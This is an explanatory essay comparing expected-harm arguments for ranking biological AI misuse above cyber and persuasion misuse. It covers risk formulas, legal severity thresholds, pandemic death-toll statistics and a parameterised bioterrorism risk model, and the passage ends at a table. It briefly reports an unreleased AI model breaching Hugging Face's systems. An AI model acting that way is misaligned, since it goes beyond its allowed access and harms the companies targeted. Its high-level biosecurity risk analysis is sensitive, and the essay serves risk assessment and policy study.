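# Expected-harm arguments for ranking biological misuse of AI above cyber and persuasion misuse

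## What does it mean to rank kinds of AI misuse by expected harm?

AI misuse means people using AI models to do harm. Three kinds get most of the attention. Biological misuse is using AI to help make or release a harmful biological agent, especially one that spreads between people. For example, a man with some science training and a grudge might ask a chatbot to coach him through growing a dangerous virus. Cyber misuse is using AI to break into, damage or steal from computer systems, or to commit fraud through them. A criminal gang might use a model to get into a hospital's network and lock its records until the hospital pays. Persuasion misuse is using AI to change beliefs or behavior on a large scale through deception or manipulation. A political operative might run ten thousand fake accounts, all written by AI, to spread an invented scandal the week before an election.

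For now, the decision about which kinds of misuse to guard against first falls mostly to the companies that build the models. They can't guard equally hard against everything. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the filters that block bioweapon-related output account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's Claude models. Strict filters also turn away some honest microbiologists. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one decision about priorities. The company also watches for fraud, malware and influence operations, but when it released Claude Opus 4, it aimed its new, stricter protections narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with biology as a major initial focus. Legislators make the same kind of choice when they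 list dangers in a statute.

### The formula

The usual measure is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm, usually given per year. Because this is an average over possible years, the harm in any actual year may be very different.

Recent risk models break this sum into pieces that somebody might be able to estimate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take one attack route at a time (ransomware against small companies, say) and multiply three numbers:

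$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. They do the multiplication twice for each route, once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. Then they subtract, and add up the differences over all routes:

$$\text{additional harm} = \sum_{\text{routes}} \left( N_{\text{AI}} P_{\text{AI}} h_{\text{AI}} - N_0 P_0 h_0 \right)$$

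Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same structure. They get *N* by multiplying the number of people or groups who would try by the attempts each makes in a year, and *P* from the chain of steps an attacker has to complete. Experts give a range for each number, and a simulation draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. They argue for quantifying risk because numbers let people compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks elsewhere. Aviation regulators, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

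Modest help with every step of an attack can raise *P* a lot. If an attack takes five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, *P* is about 3%. Help that raises the chance at every step to 70% raises *P* to about 17%, more than five times as high. But if the chance at one step stays at 1%, *P* can't exceed 1%, however good the help with the other four.

Rare, catastrophic attacks and frequent, less deadly ones can have the same expected harm. Suppose that each year one group tries to release an engineered virus, that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that success would kill a million people. The expected harm is 1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that criminals try to lock up hospital computers 200 times a year, that half of these attempts succeed, and that each success delays treatment enough to kill one patient on average. The expected harm is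 200 × 0.5 × 1, which is also 100 deaths a year.

The virus and the hospital attacks are equally bad in expected harm, but nobody living through them would guess this. After ten years, the hospital attacks would have killed about a thousand people, while the chance that the virus had killed anyone would be about one in a thousand. Harm has a heavy tail when rare, very large events account for much or most of the average. A heavy-tailed danger can look harmless for decades.

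The virus's expected harm is also much harder to estimate. A careful count of the hospital attacks could be off by perhaps a fifth. The 1 in 10,000 chance for the virus is a judgment, and if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year or 10, and the ranking changes accordingly. Anterola and colleagues had this problem when they used real data. They could estimate expected harm for cyber misuse, though they chose many of the values themselves, but they found the evidence on biology too thin to support a number they could defend. Murray and colleagues point to one solid fact about biological attacks, which is the lack of them in recent years. That sets an upper limit on how likely such attacks have been so far, but no lower limit.

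### Additional harm, and uplift over what?

A developer is responsible for the harm its own model adds, which is the part it can change. The quantity that matters for its decision is therefore additional harm, which is expected harm with a given AI capability available minus expected harm without it. This is why the risk models subtract a baseline. A related term, uplift, refers to the increase in what a single person can do with AI over what they could do with existing tools such as web search.

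If an AI model in the invented case triples the virus group's chance of success, to 3 in 10,000, and lets the hospital gangs make 260 attempts a year instead of 200, the virus accounts for 300 expected deaths a year and the hospital attacks for 130. The model has added 200 expected deaths in biology and 30 in cyber, so a developer who started with two equal dangers now has good reason to work on the virus first. But if the virus group always fails in the laboratory for reasons no chatbot can fix, the model adds nothing in biology and still adds 30 expected deaths in cyber. The order reverses because the model's uplift is different, even though a pandemic would be equally severe in both versions.

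(The tripling is not plucked from the air. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.)

Uplift depends on what the model is compared with, and developers use different baselines. In Anthropic's trials, volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet as it stood at the time, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on dangerous capabilities, instead compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Help that any rival's chatbot already gives for free still counts as uplift over the tools of 2021, but mostly doesn't if the baseline is today's tools.

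A separate clause on what OpenAI calls marginal risk lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. This follows from counting only the harm a model adds, but the result is a little uncomfortable, because five companies could each correctly find that their own model adds little to what the other four offer, even though the five together add a great deal.

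The additional harm from a model also depends on how a company releases it, so an estimate of that harm should specify who can use the model and how. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. They set the factor at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service and lower for one open only to vetted customers. The factor can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safety features.

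### Severity thresholds

In practice, lawmakers and companies set a minimum severity and concentrate on misuse that could exceed it, rather than ranking by expected harm alone.

The best-known legal threshold for catastrophic AI risk is in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will play a real part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the final text, the harm must also arise from a single incident, and that incident must come about in one of a few listed ways. The first is expert-level help with weapons, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives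 autonomous cyberattack as another. Persuasion is not on the list. Anterola and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

OpenAI sets its own bar far higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is also only one of five tests that a danger must pass before OpenAI tracks it closely:

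- there is a plausible path from the AI capability to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe;
- the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons and cyber misuse meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the earlier version of its framework, does not. OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide remedies.

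A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to comply with California and European Union law, and it lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. It also brings back "harmful manipulation" as a category, but OpenAI estimates probability and severity only for the other categories and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. When a company divides up its effort, it can easily treat a risk with no estimate as if the estimate were zero.

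Thresholds of this kind skew the ranking in two ways. The first is that they count only the harm from a single incident. In the invented case, the hospital attacks kill 100 people a year but never more than a few at a time, so they would never reach the threshold of 50 deaths in one incident. The virus would easily reach it, even though its expected harm is the same. Anterola and colleagues note a similar mismatch. They can use the $1 billion in SB 53 only as a rough point of comparison because their cyber figures are annual totals.

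The rate at which a threshold equates lives with money also tilts the ranking. California's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion equates each victim with $20 million. OpenAI's "thousands" of victims or "hundreds of billions" of dollars puts the figure nearer $100 million. The drafters may never have thought of these as exchange rates, but the higher the rate, the harder it is for a cyberattack to count as equal to an epidemic, because cyber harm comes mostly in dollars and biological harm mostly in deaths.

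OpenAI's definitions may not last. By August 2026, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of very high hacking ability. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September. The framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated its July models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the later GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. These levels measure what a model can do rather than how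 much harm to expect from it, but anyone who ranks biology first has to explain why a model reached the higher level in cybersecurity first.

Anterola and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy has no cyber threshold, although the company still tests for cyber abilities.

### The argument for putting biology first

Amodei writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", and Anthropic's post on biorisk gives much the same reasons at shorter length. Neither numbers the steps. Set out as premises, with the conclusion last, the argument runs like this:

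1. The worst biological attacks would kill far more people than the worst attacks of other kinds. Amodei thinks that some agents could cause millions of deaths if someone made a determined effort to spread them.
2. A contagious agent replicates itself. Anthropic stresses that the effects of a virus could travel far beyond the initial target, which makes it different in kind from weapons with local effects.
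3. Defenses are weak. Amodei holds that attack outruns defense in biology, and OpenAI, writing about the most dangerous new agents, sees "few available societal safeguards".
4. A lack of skill has so far held back most of the people who would want to do this, and AI removes that barrier.
5. So biological misuse carries the largest additional expected harm, and developers should guard against it first.

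Premise 4 draws on Amodei's claim that ability and motive rarely meet in one person. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to kill at random usually lacks the discipline and training. A model that patiently walks the loner through the work, as technical support walks a customer through a repair, would give someone with the motive the ability as well. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized laboratory kits have been lowering the material barriers anyway, so know-how matters more now.

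The first three premises all concern *h*, the harm per success, and would be just as true without AI. They also overlap. Self-replication is a large part of why the worst case is so bad, and weak defenses are another part, so the three premises are not separate multipliers. Only premise 4 concerns *N* and *P*, and it is the only one about the effect of AI. If it is false, a pandemic is still a terrible prospect, but the additional harm from a chatbot is small.

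The premises also don't guarantee the conclusion. A very large *h* puts biological misuse first only if *P* is not correspondingly tiny, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic gives a figure for the probability of an attack. Anthropic places the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Amodei thinks attacks probably won't follow as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over millions of people and a few years. That is a judgment about the product of the three numbers, and a reader whose estimate of *P* is a thousand times smaller can accept all four premises and still reject the ranking.

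Ranking biological misuse highest also depends on claims about the alternatives. Amodei ranks cyber misuse lower because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and because there is at least some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest. OpenAI ranks biology above chemistry because biological threats are potentially more severe, but it tracks biological and cyber capabilities side by side and does not declare either the greater danger.

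Three counterarguments stand against the ranking:

1. Cyber misuse is frequent and already here, as Amodei himself grants, so even a modest rise in the number or success of attacks adds harm every year, while the harm from an AI-assisted plague has yet to occur.
2. Persuasion reaches whole populations at once, and damage spread thinly over millions of minds could be very large without ever amounting to the single incident that the thresholds require.
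3. Instructions are not a virus, and the laboratory work of turning one into the other, together with the access to labs and materials that OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls a remaining but "not absolute" barrier, may still defeat nearly everyone whom a model could advise.

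## How much damage could a biological attack do?

The severity premise, that biology has the deadliest worst case, rests mainly on the ability of some pathogens to spread by themselves.

### Self-replication

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Each initial case leads to *R*<sup>*n*</sup> new cases in the *n*th round of infection. If *R* is 2, one case leads to two new cases in the first round, four in the second, about a thousand in the tenth and about a million in the twentieth. If each round takes five days, the outbreak reaches the twentieth round in 100 days.

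A bomber who wants ten times the casualties needs roughly ten times the explosive, but the final toll of a contagious outbreak depends very little on the attacker's resources. An outbreak that begins with ten cases is only three or four rounds of transmission, or a little over two weeks, ahead of one that begins with a single case. Both then grow until something else stops them.

This holds only while *R* stays above one. If *R* is 0.8, each starting case leads to five cases in all, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), and the outbreak dies out. Ten starting cases lead to fifty, so the harm is again proportional to the number of people the attacker infects directly.

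*R* falls during an epidemic as people recover and become immune, and it falls faster if people avoid one another. In the simplest textbook model, if *R* starts at 2 and nobody changes their behavior, the disease infects about 80% of the population before it dies out. Real populations do change their behavior. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, cites an estimate that ordinary public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

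So the severity premise has its full strength only for agents that spread between people, such as influenza or smallpox. Anthrax practically never passes from one person to another, and toxins never do. An attack with one of those could still be dreadful, but its size would depend on how much the attacker had and how many people it reached, as with a bomb. (Some computer worms copy themselves too, though what they infect is machines.)

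### Natural pandemics

There has been no deliberate pandemic in modern times, so the best evidence on how bad one could be comes from natural pandemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics from 429 BC to the spring of 2020. The table lists some of the largest and two milder influenza pandemics. Its last column shows how many people each would have killed in 2020 if it had killed the same share of the world's population.

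| Epidemic | Years | Deaths | Same share of the 2020 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1331–1353 | 75–200 million | 2.7 billion |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–542 | 25–100 million | 2.2 billion |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 194 million |
| HIV/AIDS | 1920–2020 | 25–35 million | 62 million |
| Third plague pandemic | 1855–1960 | 15–22 million | 112 million |
| Asian flu | 1957–1958 | 2 million | 5 million |
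| Hong Kong flu | 1968–1969 | 1 million | 2 million |

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) closed the list of epidemics in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They counted 3.5 million deaths in the pandemic's first 72 weeks, and more people died afterward. They also cite modeling which suggests that unchecked spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries.

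The older figures are rough, and the last column is not a forecast. Plague is treatable now, and many of the worst epidemics struck people who had no immunity to a disease long established elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. Still, the 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people when doctors already understood infection, and COVID-19 killed millions in an age with vaccines. A US government-commissioned report on risky pathogen research, which Thorstad discusses, modeled outcomes of up to 80 million deaths. If an attacker did manage to start a pandemic, millions of deaths would be ordinary by historical standards.

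### What a heavy tail does to an average

It is harder to say how many people the average pandemic kills, and calculating expected harm requires that average. The median epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 76,000 people, while the mean is 4.9 million. Three of the 72 epidemics account for almost three quarters of all the deaths. Removing the Black Death alone lowers the mean to 3 million, so the estimated danger depends heavily on whether the records include one medieval plague.

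Cirillo and Taleb wanted to know whether the mean settles down at all as the list grows. One check is to divide the largest toll by the sum of all the tolls so far. If the underlying mean is finite, this ratio should shrink toward zero as more epidemics come in, because no single one can matter much in a long enough list. It did not shrink. They then modeled the tail as a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people falls off as

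$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-1/\xi}$$

The tail parameter, *ξ*, measures how heavy the tail is, and the mean is infinite if *ξ* is 1 or more. The estimate was 1.62. At that value, an epidemic ten times as large is about a quarter as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

Of course no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. With *L* as the smallest toll that counts and *H* as the world's population, they replace each toll *Y* with

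$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

This barely changes a toll far below *H*, but it sends a toll of *H* to infinity. They fitted the power law on the stretched scale, using the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and then converted back. They call the resulting average a shadow mean, and it allows for disasters that could happen but aren't on the list. For those 25 epidemics, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. For all 72, it was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million. *ξ* also stayed above 1 when they randomly altered every death toll by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at random.

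Self-replication could produce a tail like this without any wild variation in the diseases themselves, a point that Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes about growth rates. Three diseases with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2 and 3 don't sound very different, but after twenty unchecked rounds their latest rounds would contain about 3,300, 1 million and 3.5 billion cases. More formally, suppose that an epidemic has killed *X* = *Le*<sup>*rt*</sup> people by time *t*, and that the chance of a growth rate *r* above any value *s* is *e*<sup>−*λs*</sup>, which is a thin tail. Then

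$$P(X > x) = P\left(r > \frac{\ln(x/L)}{t}\right) = \left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{-\lambda/t}$$

and the death toll follows a power law. The longer the growth lasts, the heavier its tail.

The physicist Álvaro Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and disputed the infinite mean. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail but a finite mean. Corral fitted one to the data, drew 72 artificial epidemics from it, and ran Cirillo and Taleb's checks on them. The results were almost the same as for the real data, including the ratio that does not shrink. The power law fit about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people. Below that, the log-normal fit significantly better.

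Corral seems right that 72 epidemics can't settle whether the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, so a finite mean is quite possible, as they concede in a footnote. But a finite mean could still be large. The parameters Corral reports imply about 25 million deaths per epidemic, though more than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Without those, the mean is still about 11 million, which is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's figure. The two models differ in how they treat the far tail, but in both, the plain average of past epidemics is too low and most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous events.

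Marani and colleagues also found a heavy tail in a different dataset, which covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern vaccines and treatments could affect the results. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and estimated a tail parameter of 1.40. If epidemics break out at the same rate as between 2000 and 2019, they expect one as intense as the 1918 flu about every 400 years.

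Cirillo and Taleb think policymakers should not use averages for such dangers and should plan for the extremes, as Dutch engineers build dikes for the highest sea level rather than the typical one. This view is awkward for any ranking by expected harm. Even readers who don't go that far have reason to be wary of any single figure for *h*.

### The record of deliberate attacks

Compared with all this, deliberate attacks have killed very few people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, but nobody died. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), reports that 751 people were poisoned and 45 hospitalized, and calls this the largest bioterrorist attack in US history. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and Transformer's *How worried should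 we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) describes them as the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern US history.

In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it had failed when it tried to make a weapon from anthrax. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history.

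None of these three groups used an agent that spreads readily from person to person. Their failures are good evidence that biological attacks are hard to carry out, but weak evidence of what a contagious agent would do once it was spreading. The few cases involving contagious agents were mostly the work of states or armies. In 1763, a British commander plotted to give Native Americans blankets infected with smallpox. About a hundred people died in the area that year, though nobody knows how many died because of the plot. Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had some 9,000 scientists working on diseases that included smallpox and plague. Thorstad quotes an expert who thinks even this program never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. That is a fair point about military usefulness, but a weapon that is useless in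 battle because nobody can control it might still start a pandemic.

### Does the record limit what could happen?

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, has used historical deaths to argue that the extreme outcomes are extraordinarily unlikely. In a comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, he estimates the yearly chance that a terrorist attack wipes out humanity at 4.35 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, or about one in 200 trillion. He describes this as "on priors", meaning that it is based on the historical record and doesn't account for the details of a particular weapon.

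Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) illustrates the method with war. He took annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of the world's population, fitted power laws to the worst years, and extrapolated them to human extinction. Using the 32 worst years, he estimated the chance of extinction at about 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> a year. He argues that it would take extraordinary evidence to raise that estimate to a substantial risk from a biological, nuclear or AI conflict. Weapons improved enormously over those six centuries, yet among the worst years, the probability of higher death rates still falls steeply.

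*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (Kaufman, 2023) argues that past attacks are a poor guide to the damage a future one could do. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, grants that the deadliest terrorist attack killed about 3,000 people and that the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five. But he expects technology to change who attacks. Most terrorists have political aims, for which a plague is a poor tool. A person who sincerely believed the world would be better without humans would have no use for a small attack, which would cause suffering without achieving the goal. Such people would wait until they could attempt to kill everyone, so the record would contain no smaller attacks by them.

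Grilo's numbers are less solid than their precision suggests. Before he settled on power laws, he fitted 111 types of curve to the conflict data. The median estimate was zero and the 95th percentile was about 5% a year, which he rightly rejects because humanity would almost certainly not have survived six centuries at that rate. There are no data to test the curves in the range he is estimating, so the answer depends mostly on which curve he trusts. A forecaster who treated the deadliest terrorist attack so far as a ceiling would also have missed the September 11 attacks. According to *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), they killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, yet the chance of at least one attack that size since 1968 was between 11% and 35%, too high to call the event a freak.

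The choice of which past events to count matters even more. The curve through past terrorist attacks gives a minuscule chance of the worst outcome, but treating a biological attack as another epidemic gives a much higher one. In a conference abstract on their epidemic data, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should come more often than once in 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. That is about ten orders of magnitude more likely than Grilo's estimate for extinction by terrorism, although killing most people is not quite the same as killing everyone. It is also a very bold extrapolation, to a pandemic roughly ninety times as intense as the 1918 flu. A month after his post on conflict, Grilo himself concluded that a pandemic, unlike a war, could possibly cause extinction even on priors.

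Kaufman is right that the record can't rule out a kind of attack that individuals have never been able to make. It does set a limit on the past. No biological attack has killed a million people in the 80 years since 1945, and if the yearly chance had been above about 4%, one would very probably have happened. But 4% of a million is 40,000 expected deaths a year, so this limit is far too loose to decide a ranking. The weakness in Kaufman's argument is that it explains why there is no evidence, and so it can't draw any support from the record either. It needs independent evidence that the barriers are falling and that people with such motives exist. The usual example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, and Thorstad denies that the cult ever sought to destroy humanity. (An attacker doesn't need to want extinction to start a pandemic that kills millions, however.)

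Much of this disagreement comes from using one historical record to estimate two different things. Past attacks help estimate how many people try and how often they succeed, while past epidemics help estimate the harm if a contagious agent takes hold. A model that takes the harm per successful attack from the anthrax letters will understate the danger from a contagious agent, perhaps by a factor of a million. But a model that assigns every attempted release the average death toll from Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics will overstate the danger just as badly, because the list leaves out every outbreak that killed fewer than a thousand people. Thorstad cites specialists who expect a real attack to involve a mediocre strain and crude methods, with far fewer casualties than the popular scenarios. If one release in a hundred led to a lasting epidemic, and such epidemics killed 7 million people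 on average, the average release would kill 70,000.

### Extinction and future generations

The harm counted so far can't exceed the deaths of the 8 billion or so people now alive. Some people would also count the later generations who would never exist if everybody died. Thorstad notes that effective altruists have considered futures with 10<sup>20</sup> people or many more. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, the tail dominates the expected harm. Even Grilo's probability of one in 200 trillion, multiplied by 10<sup>20</sup>, comes to more than 400,000 expected lives lost a year.

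This way of counting favors biology over most cyber or persuasion misuse, since it is easier to see how a plague could kill everyone than how fraud could. It also makes the ranking depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo objects to the weighting itself, arguing that preventing extinction soon need not make a vast and flourishing future much more likely. It may only replace a world in which humanity dies out with one that goes slightly better. If so, the benefit of preventing an attack is far smaller than the value of every life that might have followed.

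Forecasters have tried to put numbers on these outcomes. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, report on a 2022 tournament that brought together superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and specialists. These are the median forecasts for engineered pathogens by 2100, whoever makes or releases them:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
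|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' estimates are fairly close for the first two outcomes but differ a hundredfold for extinction. Going by the medians, superforecasters think about one in 80 of the catastrophes in the second row would cause human extinction, and the experts think one in three would. The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic than either group. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, though this includes a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

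Thorstad examined Ord's case and found very little argument for his estimate of 1 in 30. Europe recovered from plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in the affected regions, and the only mammal confirmed to have gone extinct from disease is a species of rat on Christmas Island. Readers replied that what matters is biotechnology decades from now, which can have no track record yet. That is true, but it is a reason for uncertainty rather than for an estimate of 1 in 30. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes "deep uncertainty" about unprecedented events.

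The experts' 1% is not much more reliable. It is the median of seven people who completed the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk. The same group's median forecast for biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction unless nearly all the danger comes later or by some other route. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their track records give little reason to prefer either group's estimate. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

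How much the disagreement matters depends on whether future people count as well as present ones. If only present people count, and each catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity, then extinction accounts for about a tenth of the expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures and about five sixths on the experts'. Even without extinction, the superforecasters' figures imply an average of some 80,000 expected deaths a year from engineered pathogens between now and 2100, almost all of them from disasters that will probably never happen.

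## How likely is an AI-assisted biological attack?

The historical record puts only a loose upper limit on how often people try to start an epidemic and succeed, so estimating the probability requires breaking an attack into steps and judging each one. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern advanced AI, did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) for attackers working alone or in groups of up to five who make a contagious virus and release it to cause an epidemic. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

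### The six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

- *A* is the number of people with a given education and enough money to equip a laboratory.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- *O* is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
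- *R* is the share who, in a given year, would put at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic.
- *E* is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people.
- *D* is the average number of deaths if it does.

The simpler formula multiplies attempts, the chance of success and harm. *A* and *R* determine the attempts; *L*, *O* and *E* determine the chance of success; and *D* determines the harm.

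Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else who has the money. The values shown are Righetti's central estimates. An arrow marks a value that changes in a future where AI gives much more help.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
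| *L*, could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| *O*, would succeed outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*, would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

*E* is 20% and *D* is 2.5 million deaths for all three groups.

The evidence is best for the first and last parameters, *A* and *D*. To estimate *A*, Righetti started from American degree statistics, excluded people without the money, and scaled the result up to the world. The estimate of *D* is based on natural epidemics, with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. That range gives little weight to the most extreme epidemics, which caused most past epidemic deaths, so 2.5 million is conservative if those epidemics should count for more.

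Experts disagree about *L*. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti settled on 1% for science graduates and 20% for PhDs, based on a virus about as complex as influenza.

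The likelihood of a successful attack depends heavily on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti assumes that after the first month, about half of them give up with each doubling of the time required, so only 8% of those who start would still be trying after a year. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. Surveyed forecasters put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. These figures imply that most of the few successes would come from people who kept going for a year or more. To make a large difference, AI would have to enable novices to succeed within three to six months, before most of them quit.

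For *O*, Righetti looked at other plots. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to get a biological agent, 10 succeeded, and in one collection of lone-attacker cases 76% of the attackers leaked something about their plans. Righetti then raised the estimate for novices, because anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would be unusually capable. (The text gives the raised figure as 50%, but the calculation uses 26%.)

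Righetti's summary tables mislabel *O* as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The body of the study defines *O* as the share who succeed, and only that definition fits the totals. Multiplying *A*, *L* and *O* for each of the three groups and adding the results gives about 98,000 people who could carry out an attack today, close to Righetti's figure of 89,000. If *O* were the share who fail, the total would be about 230,000.

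The 20% for *E* comes from three further guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which Righetti rounds up. Much of the reasoning comes from private conversations, and Righetti withholds some of it as too sensitive to publish. Together, *E* and *D* imply an average of 500,000 deaths per release. The specialists Thorstad cites expect crude attacks and would presumably put that average far lower.

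### What AI could change

In Righetti's main scenario, AI crosses two capability levels and nobody acts to limit the danger. A model reaches the first level, "AI Lab Coach", if, in a three-month randomized laboratory trial, its help raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus like influenza by 10 percentage points. It reaches the second, "AI Ops Coach", if science graduates who use it can draft an attack plan in two weeks that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

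Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. Righetti's totals come from simulations, so they don't exactly equal the product of the six parameters' central values.

| | Righetti | Median of the 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
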